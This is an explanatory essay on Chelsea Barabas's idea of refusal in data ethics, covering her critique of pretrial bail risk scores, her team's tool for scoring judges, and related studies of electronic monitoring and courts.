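# Chelsea Barabas on refusal in data ethics and the carceral state

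## What Barabas means by refusal and where the idea comes from

Chelsea Barabas is a researcher who studies the data systems of police, courts and prisons in the United States. In *Refusal in Data Ethics* (2022), an article in the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*, she argues that data scientists should turn down work that strengthens those institutions as they stand, and should use their skills to serve the communities those institutions target. She uses the word "refusal" for both. She took the term from Indigenous studies, anthropology and feminist theory, where it already meant more than saying no. Engineers who build chatbots also use the word for when a model declines a user's request, a newer sense that *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) distinguishes from the older one Barabas uses.

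Much of the article draws on her own projects. In 2016, an MIT team she belonged to wanted to audit the statistical scores judges consult when deciding whom to release before trial. Community organizers objected, and the team built a tool that scored judges instead. Her group also dropped a proposed study of electronic monitoring, she sided with critics of an experiment involving defense lawyers, and she co-wrote an open letter against research that predicts "criminality" from biometric data. Her MIT dissertation, *Uninventing Carceral Technology* (2023), sets out the larger aim of changing the conditions under which people do computing, from institutions down to personal habits, until nobody creates the harmful algorithms any more.

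According to the University of Texas at Austin, the 2022 article earned an honorable mention for the 2024 Nicholas C. Mullins Prize, which goes to graduate students' work in science and technology studies. Barabas is now a research fellow at the university's School of Information. According to her Social Science Research Council profile, *Chelsea Barabas*, she also leads research and curates for the Edgelands Institute in Houston, on projects that include an artist residency and a fellowship called No Data About Us Without Us. The profile also lists her as a member of the steering committee of the NOTICE Coalition, a national network that opposes the spread of surveillance in schools.

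### Why fairness is too narrow a question

Much technical work on data ethics tries to express fairness as a formula. Researchers check, for instance, whether a score is wrong more often about Black people than about white people, and look for ways to even out the errors. Barabas thinks this question comes too late, because somebody has already chosen whom to measure, what to count as success and which agency will act on the result. In her view, words like "fairness" and "diversity" have become euphemisms that make those earlier choices harder to talk about. She calls these choices "the code beneath the code", a phrase she borrows from the scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, meaning who gains from a piece of data work and whom it harms.

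Barabas uses recidivism, the return of former prisoners to the system through a new arrest or conviction, as an example of a choice that is easy to overlook. It has become the standard measure of how people fare after prison because courts and prisons already record it, but it reveals almost nothing about how they live. A team could predict recidivism with perfect parity between racial groups and never ask about housing or work. A fairness researcher might answer that a badly chosen measure is a fairness problem too, and Barabas cites research on such measurement errors. This objection narrows her point but doesn't defeat it, because a better measure doesn't settle whether the agency should have the tool at all.

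Barabas proposes an "ethics of encounter" in place of fairness. The term comes from *Joyful Militancy* (2017) by carla bergman and Nick Montgomery, who hold that social change happens through the way people treat one another across differences of power. Under this ethics, people use frank and often uncomfortable talk, rather than a checklist, to work out "common notions", which are shared values that they keep revising.

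Barabas's idea of refusal is clearest in a meeting her team requested with the Massachusetts Bail Fund, which helps people who cannot afford bail. The researchers proposed one study after another using the fund's data and got mostly silence in response. Near the end, the director, Atara Rich-Shea, told them that researchers often contacted the fund with their own questions, and that most of those questions harmed the people she served. Some studies sorted people into the deserving and the undeserving. Others distracted from more pressing matters or hid the violence of the policies under study. The fund would not share data with anyone who was not accountable for its use, and Rich-Shea also objected to some of the team's vocabulary. Barabas writes that the conversations continued and the team's questions improved, but she gives no before-and-after example that would let readers judge the improvement.

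### The carceral state, and who is in a position to refuse

Whether to refuse work on the courts or try to improve it depends on what one thinks the courts are doing. Barabas uses "the carceral state" to mean the whole system of state-sanctioned capture, confinement and control, including police, courts, prisons and the surveillance that happens outside them. She follows the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, who describes prison as "a set of relationships that undermine rather than stabilize everyday lives everywhere". She includes schools, banks and hospitals when the data they collect is used for punishment. She also includes military operations abroad, because governments transfer surveillance methods between foreign and domestic use.

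She also argues that officials turn to science and technology to stabilize this system when its legitimacy is in doubt. In the Progressive Era, around the start of the twentieth century, crime statistics helped to equate Blackness with danger. In the 1960s, modernized crime reporting blurred the distinction between social unrest and crime, and during the Cold War the US government exported police surveillance methods to track "enemies of the state". Barabas saw the same pattern in her own time, as foundations and government agencies paid for "smart" and "evidence based" reform while a growing movement called for the abolition of prisons and police.

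Most of the argument rests on this premise, and Barabas covers it quickly, in a paragraph that relies on other scholars' books and includes no case in which statistics restrained the police. She thinks the system is not simply broken, and that repairs therefore tend to make it stronger. But a reader who believes the courts are broken but fixable could take the same history as a reason to want better statistics.

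Barabas addresses what she calls computational practitioners, meaning anyone in academia, industry or government who does data-centered research, design or debate. Many of them have bargaining power because organizations want their skills, so they can question a project's purpose and leave if they meet resistance. The people targeted by carceral data systems often get no chance to decline. Barabas therefore wants practitioners with bargaining power to refuse in solidarity with people who lack it, which she calls secondhand refusal. *A Genealogy of Refusal* quotes the feminist writer Sara Ahmed, who makes a similar point more strongly, that people in less precarious positions may have a political obligation to say no for others or alongside them.

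In a footnote, Barabas limits the claim to relatively privileged practitioners, since a software engineer at Google can afford to walk away and an hourly data-entry worker on the same platform often can't. She counts students and early-career researchers among the privileged, which overstates the privilege of those who depend on one supervisor's grant. Still, students do sometimes refuse. Barabas cites Graeff's *The Responsibility to Not Design and the Need for Citizen Professionalism* (2020), which describes student teams in two programs at Olin College of Engineering. In fall 2019, the teams decided not to design systems that outside partners had requested because they thought the systems might do harm.

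Barabas took the term secondhand refusal from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who introduced it in *Informed Refusal* (2016), a study of people who say no to medicine and genetics. One of her cases is a pilot project that the UK Border Agency began in 2009. It used DNA ancestry tests, and isotope analysis of samples such as hair and nails, to check whether asylum seekers who claimed to be Somali came from Somalia. Applicants could formally decline to give samples, but officials could count a refusal against their credibility. Benjamin could quote refugee advocates, as well as geneticists who called the science worthless for this purpose, but not applicants, who had too much to lose by speaking. She therefore called the refusal secondhand.

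Benjamin grants that the project would probably have continued without these outside critics, but she concludes that institutions should not rely on advocates and whistle-blowers, and should create ways for the people they target to "voice dissent on their own terms". Barabas recommends as a practice what Benjamin saw as the symptom of a missing right, though Barabas calls it only a first step.

### Two modes of refusal

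Barabas uses "refusal" to mean rejecting the categories, assumptions and problem definitions that come with an offer of data work, in order to renegotiate them. The result may be a different project or none. She divides refusal into two modes.

Refusal as resistance means spotting data work that reinforces oppressive conditions, and declining it. Barabas warns of three pitfalls:

- "Proving" harm: gathering statistics on an injury to persuade an authority that has long had evidence enough.
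- Deficit narratives: describing a group by its supposed failings, as when arrest records stand in for dangerousness.
- Optimizing harmful systems: making police, courts or prisons more efficient, and so helping them to grow.

The last of these matches what Gilmore calls a reformist reform, a change that improves a harmful system while widening its reach.

Refusal as re-centering the margins concerns what practitioners do after saying no. They hand over resources and decisions to the communities that the data work affects, and support what those communities are already doing. Barabas wants practitioners to build long relationships in one place, at the pace of local partners rather than academic publishing. She also asks technical people to learn the organizers' vocabulary, whereas the usual effort goes into teaching organizers technical vocabulary.

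Barabas still accepts data as a supplementary resource in campaigns that other people lead, and she has worked that way herself. In 2018 CourtWatch MA, a volunteer project in Massachusetts, began recording what judges and prosecutors decided in open court. Court rules kept visitors from bringing in phones or computers, so the observers wrote everything by hand. Barabas and a few colleagues worked out how to enter and clean the data and recruited university students to type it in, while the organizers set the goals. In San Diego, technology workers read government contracts to check official claims about new surveillance equipment. The researcher James Kilgore and his collaborator Eteng Ettah work on the Mapping E-carceration project, which follows the spread of electronic monitoring and similar controls and treats personal testimony as data. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*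 (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) examines related choices in housing-justice campaigns, where activists use data while refusing to let it dominate.

By this point, "refusal" covers declining a study, redirecting a study to examine judges, and typing up other people's notes. This breadth makes refusal harder to distinguish from ordinary consultation. If a project that changes its research question after criticism counts as refusal, the difference lies in who had the power to stop the project, and Barabas does not always say who that was.

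### What she takes from earlier writers

The academic use of "refusal" began in Indigenous studies. *Practising refusal as relating otherwise* (2023) credits it to Audra Simpson and Glen Coulthard and follows its spread into education, geography and the study of anti-Blackness. Simpson, an anthropologist, did fieldwork in Kahnawà:ke, her own Mohawk community in Canada. She asked about membership, a painful subject because Canadian law had for generations stripped Indian status from women who married white men. One man kept telling her that "no one seems to know". He knew that Simpson knew his situation. She did not press him, and she left the details out of what she published.

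Tuck and Yang (2014), in *R-Words*, base a research method on that silence. They distinguish the interviewee's refusal to tell, the researcher's refusal to write, and the community's refusal to let a colonial state define it. They conclude from these that limits on knowledge can be productive, "indeed a good thing", a passage Barabas quotes near the start of her article. They also criticize what Tuck has called damage-centered research, which records a group's injuries in the hope that an outside judge will order repair. They say the repair rarely comes, and the group is left with a story that it is broken. Barabas's objection to "proving" harm applies this argument to courts and police, as does her impatience with studies of questions that already have answers. Tuck and Yang list situations in which research is the wrong intervention, such as when it is meant to convince people who are completely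 closed to hearing it.

They also illustrate the alternative with the work of the artist Ken Gonzales-Day, who altered photographs of lynchings in California and the Southwest, removing the victim and the rope so that the viewer sees only the crowd. Barabas prefers to make the same shift with court data by "studying up", which means making powerful people the object of research.

Barabas does not discuss one caution in *R-Words*. Tuck and Yang ask readers not to use Indigenous sovereignty as a metaphor in other settings, since the struggle to have it recognized is real. Barabas borrows the idea of productive limits but makes no claim to sovereignty for defendants or bail funds, so she avoids the most serious form of this problem. But Simpson's test for when to stop was whether the data would still help her nation's sovereignty or complicate the stereotypes about it. In a city's criminal courts,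 it is harder to say who the community is and who speaks for it. Anthropologists have not settled the matter for their own field either. *Refusal and Aporia* (2026), in *American Anthropologist*, examines what refusal implies in practice for a discipline so central to defining what it means to be human.

Carole McGranahan, another anthropologist on whom Barabas draws, described refusal in 2016 as "generative and strategic", a move toward one practice or community and away from another. Barabas uses the same two adjectives, and the computer scientist Jonathan Zong quotes the line in his MIT dissertation, *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (2024). *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), a study of how older Korean immigrants use technology, draws on McGranahan to distinguish resistance, in which people contend with a dominant system,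 from refusal, which "establishes a relationship of equals". Barabas separates the two less strictly than McGranahan, calling her first mode "refusal as resistance". Rich-Shea's answer to the researchers fits McGranahan's sense of refusal well, while an engineer who argues with an employer about a prison contract is closer to resisting.

The second mode takes its name from bell hooks's idea of the margins as a place of "radical possibility" as well as need, where people think and live in ways the center does not control. The term "deficit narratives" comes from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism* (2020). Barabas draws on Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who writes on the ethics of information technology, to argue against the obvious compromise of inviting affected people into the design process. Hoffmann argues that this kind of inclusion makes dependence on exclusive expertise seem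 normal. Barabas concludes that communities need control of money and decisions, which a seat in a technologist's workshop does not give them.

Hoffmann also co-wrote the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia, Cowan et al., 2019), which its ten authors drafted around a workshop at the University of Michigan. Each of its 32 numbered points pairs a refusal with a commitment. The point closest to Barabas's subject begins "We refuse tech solutionism as a moral cover for punitive data logics" and gives racist predictive policing as an example. Its second half begins "We commit to feminist problem-solving", which the authors explain as treating the logic of a data system as reflecting unequal power. Barabas's two modes are likewise supposed to pair a refusal with a commitment.

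On its face, secondhand refusal conflicts with another point in the *Manifest-No*, which refuses to let people in positions of privilege "make the decisions on behalf of those without". A data scientist who turns down a study may be turning down something that people in jail would have wanted. Barabas's remedy is to consult organizers and, over time, let them make the decision. That answers the objection only to the extent that the organizers represent the people in jail.

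### Refusal by the people whose data is at stake

In *Data Refusal From Below* (2023), Zong and J. Nathan Matias, a communication scholar at Cornell, instead take the standpoint of people who refuse to give up their data or to let an institution use it. They treat such refusals as acts of design because the refusers are reshaping a system. They analyze every refusal under four facets: autonomy, time, power and cost.

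Autonomy concerns whose interests a refusal serves. Someone who declines to be tracked online protects themselves, whereas members of the Salus Coop, a cooperative that Zong describes, donate health data to researchers on terms the group sets. Time concerns whether a refusal responds to a past harm or prevents a future one. When people learned in 2019 that IBM had used their Flickr photographs in a dataset for training face recognition, they could only react. Power, for Zong and Matias, concerns how far a refusal makes change possible. Cost is the penalty for refusing, which a group may be able to reduce or spread among its members.

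Zong and Matias object that earlier writing has dwelt on what designers and policymakers can do inside powerful institutions. They warn that scholars who write this way risk entrenching theories of change that depend on "the decisions and goodwill of elites". They cite a 2020 essay by Barabas among the work that developed the concept of refusal, without singling her out. Zong adds in his dissertation that he does not mean to dismiss refusals by technology workers and academics, which he sees as parallel and complementary to refusal from below. Barabas cites both men and thanks Zong in her acknowledgements.

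The objection applies to her first mode, whose actors are practitioners, as she notes in a footnote. It is less fair to the article as a whole, because the refusals that changed her own work came from outside the university, from the organizers in 2016 and from Rich-Shea, and she presents herself as someone who had to be told no. The four facets show why Rich-Shea's refusal worked. It protected a group, came before any study had begun, opened a longer negotiation, and cost the fund little, because the fund held data that the researchers wanted. A person awaiting trial has no such data to withhold, since the court already has the record from which it computes a score. Barabas's article offers that person no way to refuse except through someone else.

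## Bail risk scores and the decision to measure judges instead

In the United States, a judge usually decides within days of an arrest whether to jail the accused until trial, release them on a promise to return, or release them with conditions such as cash bail or an electronic monitor. Many courts now give the judge a pretrial risk assessment, a statistical score of how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Barabas first tried to improve these scores but came to oppose them, and that change is the fullest example of refusal in her work.

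### How a score reaches the judge

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes how courts usually produce a bail risk score. Court officers look up the defendant's criminal record and often ask about family, work and housing. Software then compares this information with many past cases and produces a score. Most tools use regression, which weights each fact by how well it predicted the outcome in those cases. Only twelve US jurisdictions had such a tool in 2000. By Esthappan's count, eleven states now use them statewide, as do 228 counties elsewhere.

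New York City's version runs from 0 to 25, with higher scores for people more likely to return to court. Staff interview people in the holding cells and award points on seven factors, and the judge, prosecutor and defense all see the result. Goh, Rempel and Weill report in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025) that people with a score of 25 had a 96% chance of attending every court date, while people with 11 or less had a chance below 50%. The score leads to one of three recommendations: release without conditions, "consider all options", or no recommendation for unconditional release. The cutoffs are a policy choice, and New York sets them higher for people charged with violent felonies, although these defendants return to court more reliably than others.

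Reformers mainly wanted the scores to replace cash bail, which keeps people in jail because they are poor. Esthappan cites an estimate that the median bail amount equals two-thirds of a typical defendant's annual income. Hearings last a few minutes, and judges differ widely in how they treat similar cases. Scores were supposed to help judges consistently base release on whether a defendant was likely to return to court rather than on whether they could pay.

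### The audit that organizers declined

In 2016, Barabas's team planned a platform on which court administrators could check bail risk scores for accuracy and bias. Barabas recalls that the researchers hoped fairer and more transparent scores would lead judges to release more people. They invited a group of community organizers to help design the platform, but the organizers said no. The organizers thought the main problem was that the scores measured the supposed danger of people awaiting trial and left out a punitive courtroom culture, not that the scores were inaccurate or that judges ignored them. They suggested using the same court records to study how judges decide.

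Barabas places this exchange early in the project, but her published views changed more slowly. In November 2017, she and ten other Harvard and MIT researchers signed *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*. The state Senate had just passed a bill requiring a pretrial risk assessment. The signatories wrote that such tools "may have a place" in the system and might sometimes do better than existing practice. They asked legislators to study the matter first, set criteria for fairness, test any tool on local data, and separate the risk of a missed hearing from the risk of a new crime. They did not recommend collecting data on how individual judges decide.

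*Interventions over Predictions*, written by Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) for a February 2018 conference, went further, arguing that the debate about bias and accuracy had neglected the purpose of the scores. Regression finds facts that accompany later arrests, but these don't show a court how to prevent the arrests. In an example the paper takes from the researchers Prins and Reich, heavy policing causes both more arrests and more resentment of the police, so resentment predicts arrest. A court might then order treatment for a defendant's attitudes, but the arrests would continue because the policing had not changed.

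The paper proposed using statistics for diagnosis, by testing which interventions lower risk, in randomized trials where possible. It cited a Philadelphia trial in which light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. Barabas's later position differed from the paper's. The paper cited a Florida study of electronic monitoring without criticism, but her 2022 article treats that study as a warning. She also later sided with critics of a randomized trial of lawyers at bail hearings.

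By 2019, she had turned against the scores. In *Beyond Bias*, Barabas (2019) argued that formal fairness criteria and "best practices", both of which she had recommended to the legislators, do not address whether predictive tools reinforce punitive practices. That July, she and 26 other researchers issued an open statement, which she announced with the data scientist Karthik Dinakar and the lawyer Colin Doyle in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*. The same three wrote a New York Times opinion article, *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools*, which called the tools "fundamentally flawed". Their main example was the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score that flags some people as a risk for violence. By the tool's own estimate, 92% of the people it flags will not be arrested for a violent crime before trial.

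Defenders answer, in Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, that the scores are meant to rank people by relative risk, not absolute risk. Both sides can be right about the arithmetic. The opinion article gives a rate of 2% for violent arrests among people released in Washington, DC. If that were the average everywhere, a flagged group with a rate of 8% would have four times the average risk, but jailing the whole group would still mean jailing 92 people out of every 100 who would not have been arrested for violence. The flag is informative, but a judge who sees only the flag may imagine a risk far above 8%.

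### What arrest records measure

Barabas's objection to arrest data would stand even if the predictions were better. She considers treating arrests as a measure of danger one of the deficit narratives that practitioners should refuse. An arrest depends on both what a person did and where the police were looking. If 100 people in each of two neighborhoods carry illegal drugs, and police search 30 of them in one neighborhood and 10 in the other, the same conduct produces three times as many arrests in the first. A model trained on those arrests will rate drug carriers there as three times the risk. Nobody can correct the error from the arrest records alone, because they contain nothing about the people police did not search.

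This argument is strongest against scores that predict new arrests or charges, such as COMPAS, a commercial tool that the news organization ProPublica examined in Broward County, Florida, in 2016. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS disproportionately gave high-risk labels to Black defendants who later faced no new charges.

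The argument is weaker against scores that predict missed court dates, which do not depend on police patrols in the same way. Under New York City's score, which is of this kind, 87% of Black, 88% of Hispanic and 85% of white defendants received a recommendation of unconditional release from 2021 to 2023. Goh and colleagues suggest that the choice to predict missed court dates may explain why the score doesn't show the racial gap found in other tools. Unequal policing can still affect the score, since past convictions and warrants lower it.

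### Building a score for judges

Barabas, Doyle, JB Rubinovitz and Dinakar describe their alternative in *Studying Up* (2020), which takes its name from a debate among anthropologists. Their tool estimates the risk that a judge will unlawfully deprive someone of liberty before trial. A companion document, *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, describes how they built it.

Ordinary tools predict "failure to appear", so the researchers chose to predict "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, which they defined as any bail decision after which the person stays in jail for more than 48 hours. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of arrest and must review the decision if the person is still in jail 24 hours later. The researchers assumed that anyone still in jail after that point was held on unaffordable bail and without due process of law.

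The data came from court records that the researchers had obtained for an earlier study of judges' bail decisions. By their account, the state, which they do not name, paused that study because it thought using its own data to examine judges was too politically risky. The team later reused the records for the tool. They also searched the web by hand for each judge's age, marital status and education. Courts collect such facts about defendants but not judges, and the team wanted to know whether they would be as predictive for judges.

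After removing invalid entries and outliers, the researchers used a chi-squared test to pick out the most predictive facts. The test checks whether two things occur together more often than chance would explain. They tried three kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A stochastic boosting machine builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Boosting worked best, with a ROC AUC of 79%. HunchLab, a predictive policing product, used the same type of model.

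AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. For example, a model might give scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two decisions that led to more than 48 hours in jail, and scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that did not. Pairing each decision in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs. The 0.8 is higher than all three scores in the second group and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, an AUC of about 83%. Guessing would give 50%. An AUC of 79% therefore means that the model gives the higher score to the decision that led to long detention in 79% of such pairs, not that 79% of its predictions are correct.

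The team called its result a substantial improvement over existing scores for defendants, citing an AUC of 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment and an accuracy of 65% for COMPAS. These comparisons are very weak evidence, because accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If 90% of people go home within 48 hours, a model that predicts "home" for everyone is 90% accurate but has an AUC of only 50%.

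The comparison with the Public Safety Assessment at least uses the same measure, although Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) gives 64.4% for that tool's failure-to-appear model. But the outcomes are very different, because whether someone is in jail two days after a bail decision follows closely from the decision itself, while a missed hearing may depend on a sick child or a broken-down car weeks later. An ordinary defendant score can also do just as well. New York City's reached an AUC of 79.6% on cases from 2022 and 2023. The judge model's description mentions no test on cases kept out of its training, so its figure may also overstate its accuracy.

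It is harder to tell whether a "failure to adhere" violates the Constitution. A person may remain in jail for more than 48 hours because relatives need another day to raise the money, or because of a warrant in a different case. A judge may have held the required review, considered the person's finances and left the bail unchanged. CommonWealth Beacon's *On bail policy, Massachusetts must catch up* describes a ruling by the state's highest court that requires judges to consider finances when they set bail, but judges can still set bail that someone cannot pay. The measure also misses unlawful detentions that end within 48 hours. It identifies decisions worth reviewing, but a lawyer would have to read the files to determine which ones broke the law.

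Ordinary risk scores have the same defect. "Failure to appear" covers both a person who fled the state and a person who missed the bus, and the 2019 statement that Barabas signed objects to definitions that are "inexact and overly broad". The judge tool scores judges instead of defendants but has the same problem, so it is a good way to show judges what being scored is like but a poor basis for disciplining them.

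### What happens when judges override the scores

In a 2022 article, Barabas says that the scores had not significantly changed judges' decisions. In Kentucky, for example, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points once the assessment became mandatory if judges had followed the recommendations in every case, according to a report from the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

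Defenders of the scores see this as a reason to get judges to use them. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* records that nineteen scholars endorsed an open letter defending the tools after the Pretrial Justice Institute called for their abolition. Later evidence has strengthened the defenders' position. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who often followed recommendations to release with judges who seldom did. The frequent followers released more than three times as many people, which is partly true by definition, since following a recommendation to release means releasing someone. More importantly, recidivism was no higher among the defendants assigned to them, and racial disparities in detention shrank as judges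 followed the recommendations more often.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested judges' overrides of bail risk scores in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the decisions of judges who overrode the scores with those the algorithm alone would have made at the same release rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and were much less likely than the other judges to have worked in law enforcement.

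The New York City report is the largest test of the point Barabas and the defenders disagree on. Goh and colleagues examined 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances after arrest) from 2021 to 2023. The score led to a recommendation of unconditional release in 88% of cases. Judges followed that recommendation in only 30% of the violent felony cases that received it, and the rate differed by race.

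| Violent felony cases in which the score recommended unconditional release | Judge granted it | Judge set bail |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic defendants | 32% | 39% |
| White defendants | 43% | 29% |

The gap of 17 percentage points between Black and white defendants fell to nine after the researchers controlled for other factors. Much of the gap arose because judges gave extra weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score had already counted. The researchers could not tell whether judges had looked at the score. They also report that 92% of people charged with violent felonies who had the recommendation and were released attended every court date. Judges chose whom to release, so the people they kept in jail might have done somewhat worse.

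In these cases, the recommendations were similar for each racial group, and the gap opened when judges made their decisions. This supports Barabas's view that researchers should study judges. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports a Massachusetts result that also supports her view. After the state required judges in 2017 to consider people's finances when setting bail, pretrial detention fell by 40% for white people and by 3.1% for Black people. The RAND and mid-Atlantic findings favor the defenders, because they suggest that most judges would release more people, or predict better, by deferring to the score. These findings also count against the organizers of 2016, who had said that judges' failure to follow the scores was not the main problem.

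The New York study also complicates the choice between scoring defendants and scoring judges. It used a score to decide which defendants were similar, and so could show that judges treated similar people differently. Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* (2026) describes a study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments that relied instead on the fairly random assignment of cases to judges. Former prosecutors and police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention than judges with no background in law enforcement or legal services, and they set bail about 32% higher. A researcher who followed Barabas and gave up defendant scores could still compare judges this way.

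It is less certain that courts could get judges to defer to the scores. The *Times* article quotes a judge who did not want to be the one who releases somebody who "goes out and does something horrible". A recommendation may ease that fear. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same, and Albright, who studied the change in Kentucky, proposes that judges suffer less for a visible mistake if the decision followed official advice. But judges can also use the scores as cover for severity, and the 27 judges Esthappan interviewed invoked them selectively to justify punitive conditions. Defenders who want the scores used better therefore have to argue for changing judges' incentives, which brings them closer to the organizers than either side might expect.

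### Who controls the records

All of this research depends on access to records. The Inquest study was possible only because New York's bail reform law required courts to publish detailed arraignment data. The state that paused the MIT study had no such obligation. Two of Barabas's cases from Massachusetts concern groups that kept their own records. Both are examples of her second mode of refusal, in which practitioners hand decisions to the people affected.

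The first is the Massachusetts Bail Fund, which would not give Barabas's team its data without accountability for how the data would be used. To a researcher, this looks much like the state's decision, since both put useful records out of reach. By Barabas's principles, they differ because the fund was protecting people who had been in jail, while the state was avoiding questions about officials with the power to put them there. The fund's refusal may still have withheld useful evidence against cash bail, a possibility Barabas does not discuss. Its records could show how many people return to court when none of their own money is at stake.

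CourtWatch MA, the second case, created records that the public had lacked. Its organizers wanted to expose "the decisions judges and prosecutors make about neighbors every day", and Barabas's small group helped turn the volunteers' handwritten notes into a database. She admits that computer scientists are unlikely to regard data entry as cutting-edge, and quotes two researchers on the gap between the work universities reward and the work that helps communities. The method is also limited in practice, because a volunteer in the public seats can write down the bail a judge sets but needs the jail's records to find out whether the person was still in jail 48 hours later.

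## Studies of electronic monitoring and defense lawyers that she declined or opposed

Researchers who set out to "prove" harm often share Barabas's aims, but she sees a pitfall in their approach. She illustrates it with two studies she knew firsthand, an evaluation of electronic monitors that her team turned down and a Texas experiment with defense lawyers that bail funds opposed in 2020. The Texas researchers have since published their results, so part of her argument can now be tested.

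### Why she distrusts proof of harm

Her simplest objection, which Tuck and Yang share, is that proving harm rarely leads to change. She cites Gilmore's finding that scientific evidence of how punishment harms people of color has mostly failed in court. She also quotes the artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha, who calls the idea that enough of the right evidence can overcome structural racism "nothing more than a myth".

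Barabas adds that such studies give researchers more authority than witnesses. People who have been in jail can describe what it did to them, but researchers doing a statistical study treat those accounts as guesses until the data support them. If the data don't, perhaps because the records are sparse, officials have a reason to discount the testimony.

She also worries that calls for more data can cause delay by letting officials appear to act while nothing changes. In 2015, amid protests against police brutality, FBI Director James Comey called for "more and better data" about the people police arrest. The historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad took this to imply that nobody yet understood the problem. Comey is an awkward example for Barabas, because the federal government had no reliable count of people killed by police in 2015, and many critics of the police wanted one. Whether a call for data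 is a delaying tactic depends on how much people already know about the question.

### A finding that prison helps children

Barabas's example of a misleading measure is *The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration*, by the economists Norris, Pecenco and Weaver (2021). They used Ohio records and the near-random assignment of cases to harsher and more lenient judges, and found that a parent's incarceration lowered a child's chance of later incarceration by about five percentage points. Barabas quotes their claim that "contrary to conventional wisdom, parental incarceration has beneficial effects on children". She objects that the main benefit they measured was a lower chance of being charged, convicted or incarcerated before age 25, and that they barely engaged with existing research on the harms.

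A boy who stays out of trouble because his father's sentence frightened him counts as a success on this measure, even if he spent two years in foster care. Charges, like arrests, depend partly on policing, so moving to a quieter neighborhood could reduce them.

The study deserves fairer treatment than Barabas gives it, though. The economists also found that the children lived in better neighborhoods as adults. Their estimates for school performance and teenage parenthood were imprecise but ruled out large effects in either direction. Comparing judges also avoids a common weakness of research on prisoners' families, which is that the children may have been worse off before the parent went to prison. The result applies only to parents in borderline cases, whom some judges would imprison and others would not. In those cases the study may well be right about crime, but "beneficial effects on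 children" is a much broader claim than court records can support.

### The monitoring study her team turned down

While Barabas's team was negotiating for a state's court data, an official suggested that they use it to evaluate electronic monitoring of people awaiting trial. This was not their topic, but agreeing might have helped them get the data. Before answering, they consulted James Kilgore, who studies electronic monitoring and campaigns against it. He warned them against any evaluation limited to court data and pointed to a widely cited Florida study as an example of what could go wrong.

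In that study, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Electronic Monitoring* (2010), Bales, Mann and colleagues compared more than 5,000 people on monitors with more than 260,000 others under supervision in the community. They concluded that monitoring cut the risk of failure, which included absconding and breaking the rules of supervision as well as new crimes, by 31%. The people studied were serving sentences, not awaiting trial, so the result would not have applied directly to the study the official proposed.

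The monitors were not assigned at random, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated each person's probability of getting a monitor, called the propensity score, from recorded facts such as age and past offenses. They then compared monitored and unmonitored people with similar scores. If the scores capture everything that affects both who gets a monitor and who fails, any remaining difference in failure rates comes from the monitor. The Florida researchers used 122 of these facts, or covariates, and called the richness of the set "quite extraordinary".

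The method can still go wrong, as an invented example shows. Two hundred people have identical records, and therefore identical propensity scores. Officers put monitors on 100 of them, preferring people with a stable home, where the device can be charged. As a result, 80 of the monitored people have stable housing, compared with 40 of the unmonitored. The monitor makes no difference to whether people fail supervision, but 20% of those with stable housing fail and 50% of those without it do.

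- Monitored: 16 of the 80 with housing fail and 10 of the 20 without it, for a total of 26%.
- Unmonitored: 8 of the 40 with housing fail and 30 of the 60 without it, for a total of 38%.

Monitoring seems to cut failure by almost a third, but housing explains the whole apparent effect. Adding more covariates would help only if some of them were closely correlated with housing. The error can also run the other way, because monitoring would look less effective than it is if officers preferred to monitor people with unstable lives.

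Kilgore objected that the Florida scores left out employment, housing and the strictness of the supervising officer, which he said most analysts and former prisoners consider the most important causes of recidivism. Without them, he wrote, the study was "merely an exercise in statistical gamesmanship". His objection doesn't show that the 31% figure is wrong, or whether it is too high or too low, but it does show that the scores could include 122 variables and still omit important ones.

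Barabas's team could have done the study and stated its limits. Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured factor's effect would have to be to account for the result, and they can interview a sample of people about housing and work. A careful study that found no benefit might have helped Kilgore's campaign. A statistical study can also include the accounts of people on monitors. Bales and colleagues interviewed them as part of their research, and many described trouble with jobs and family.

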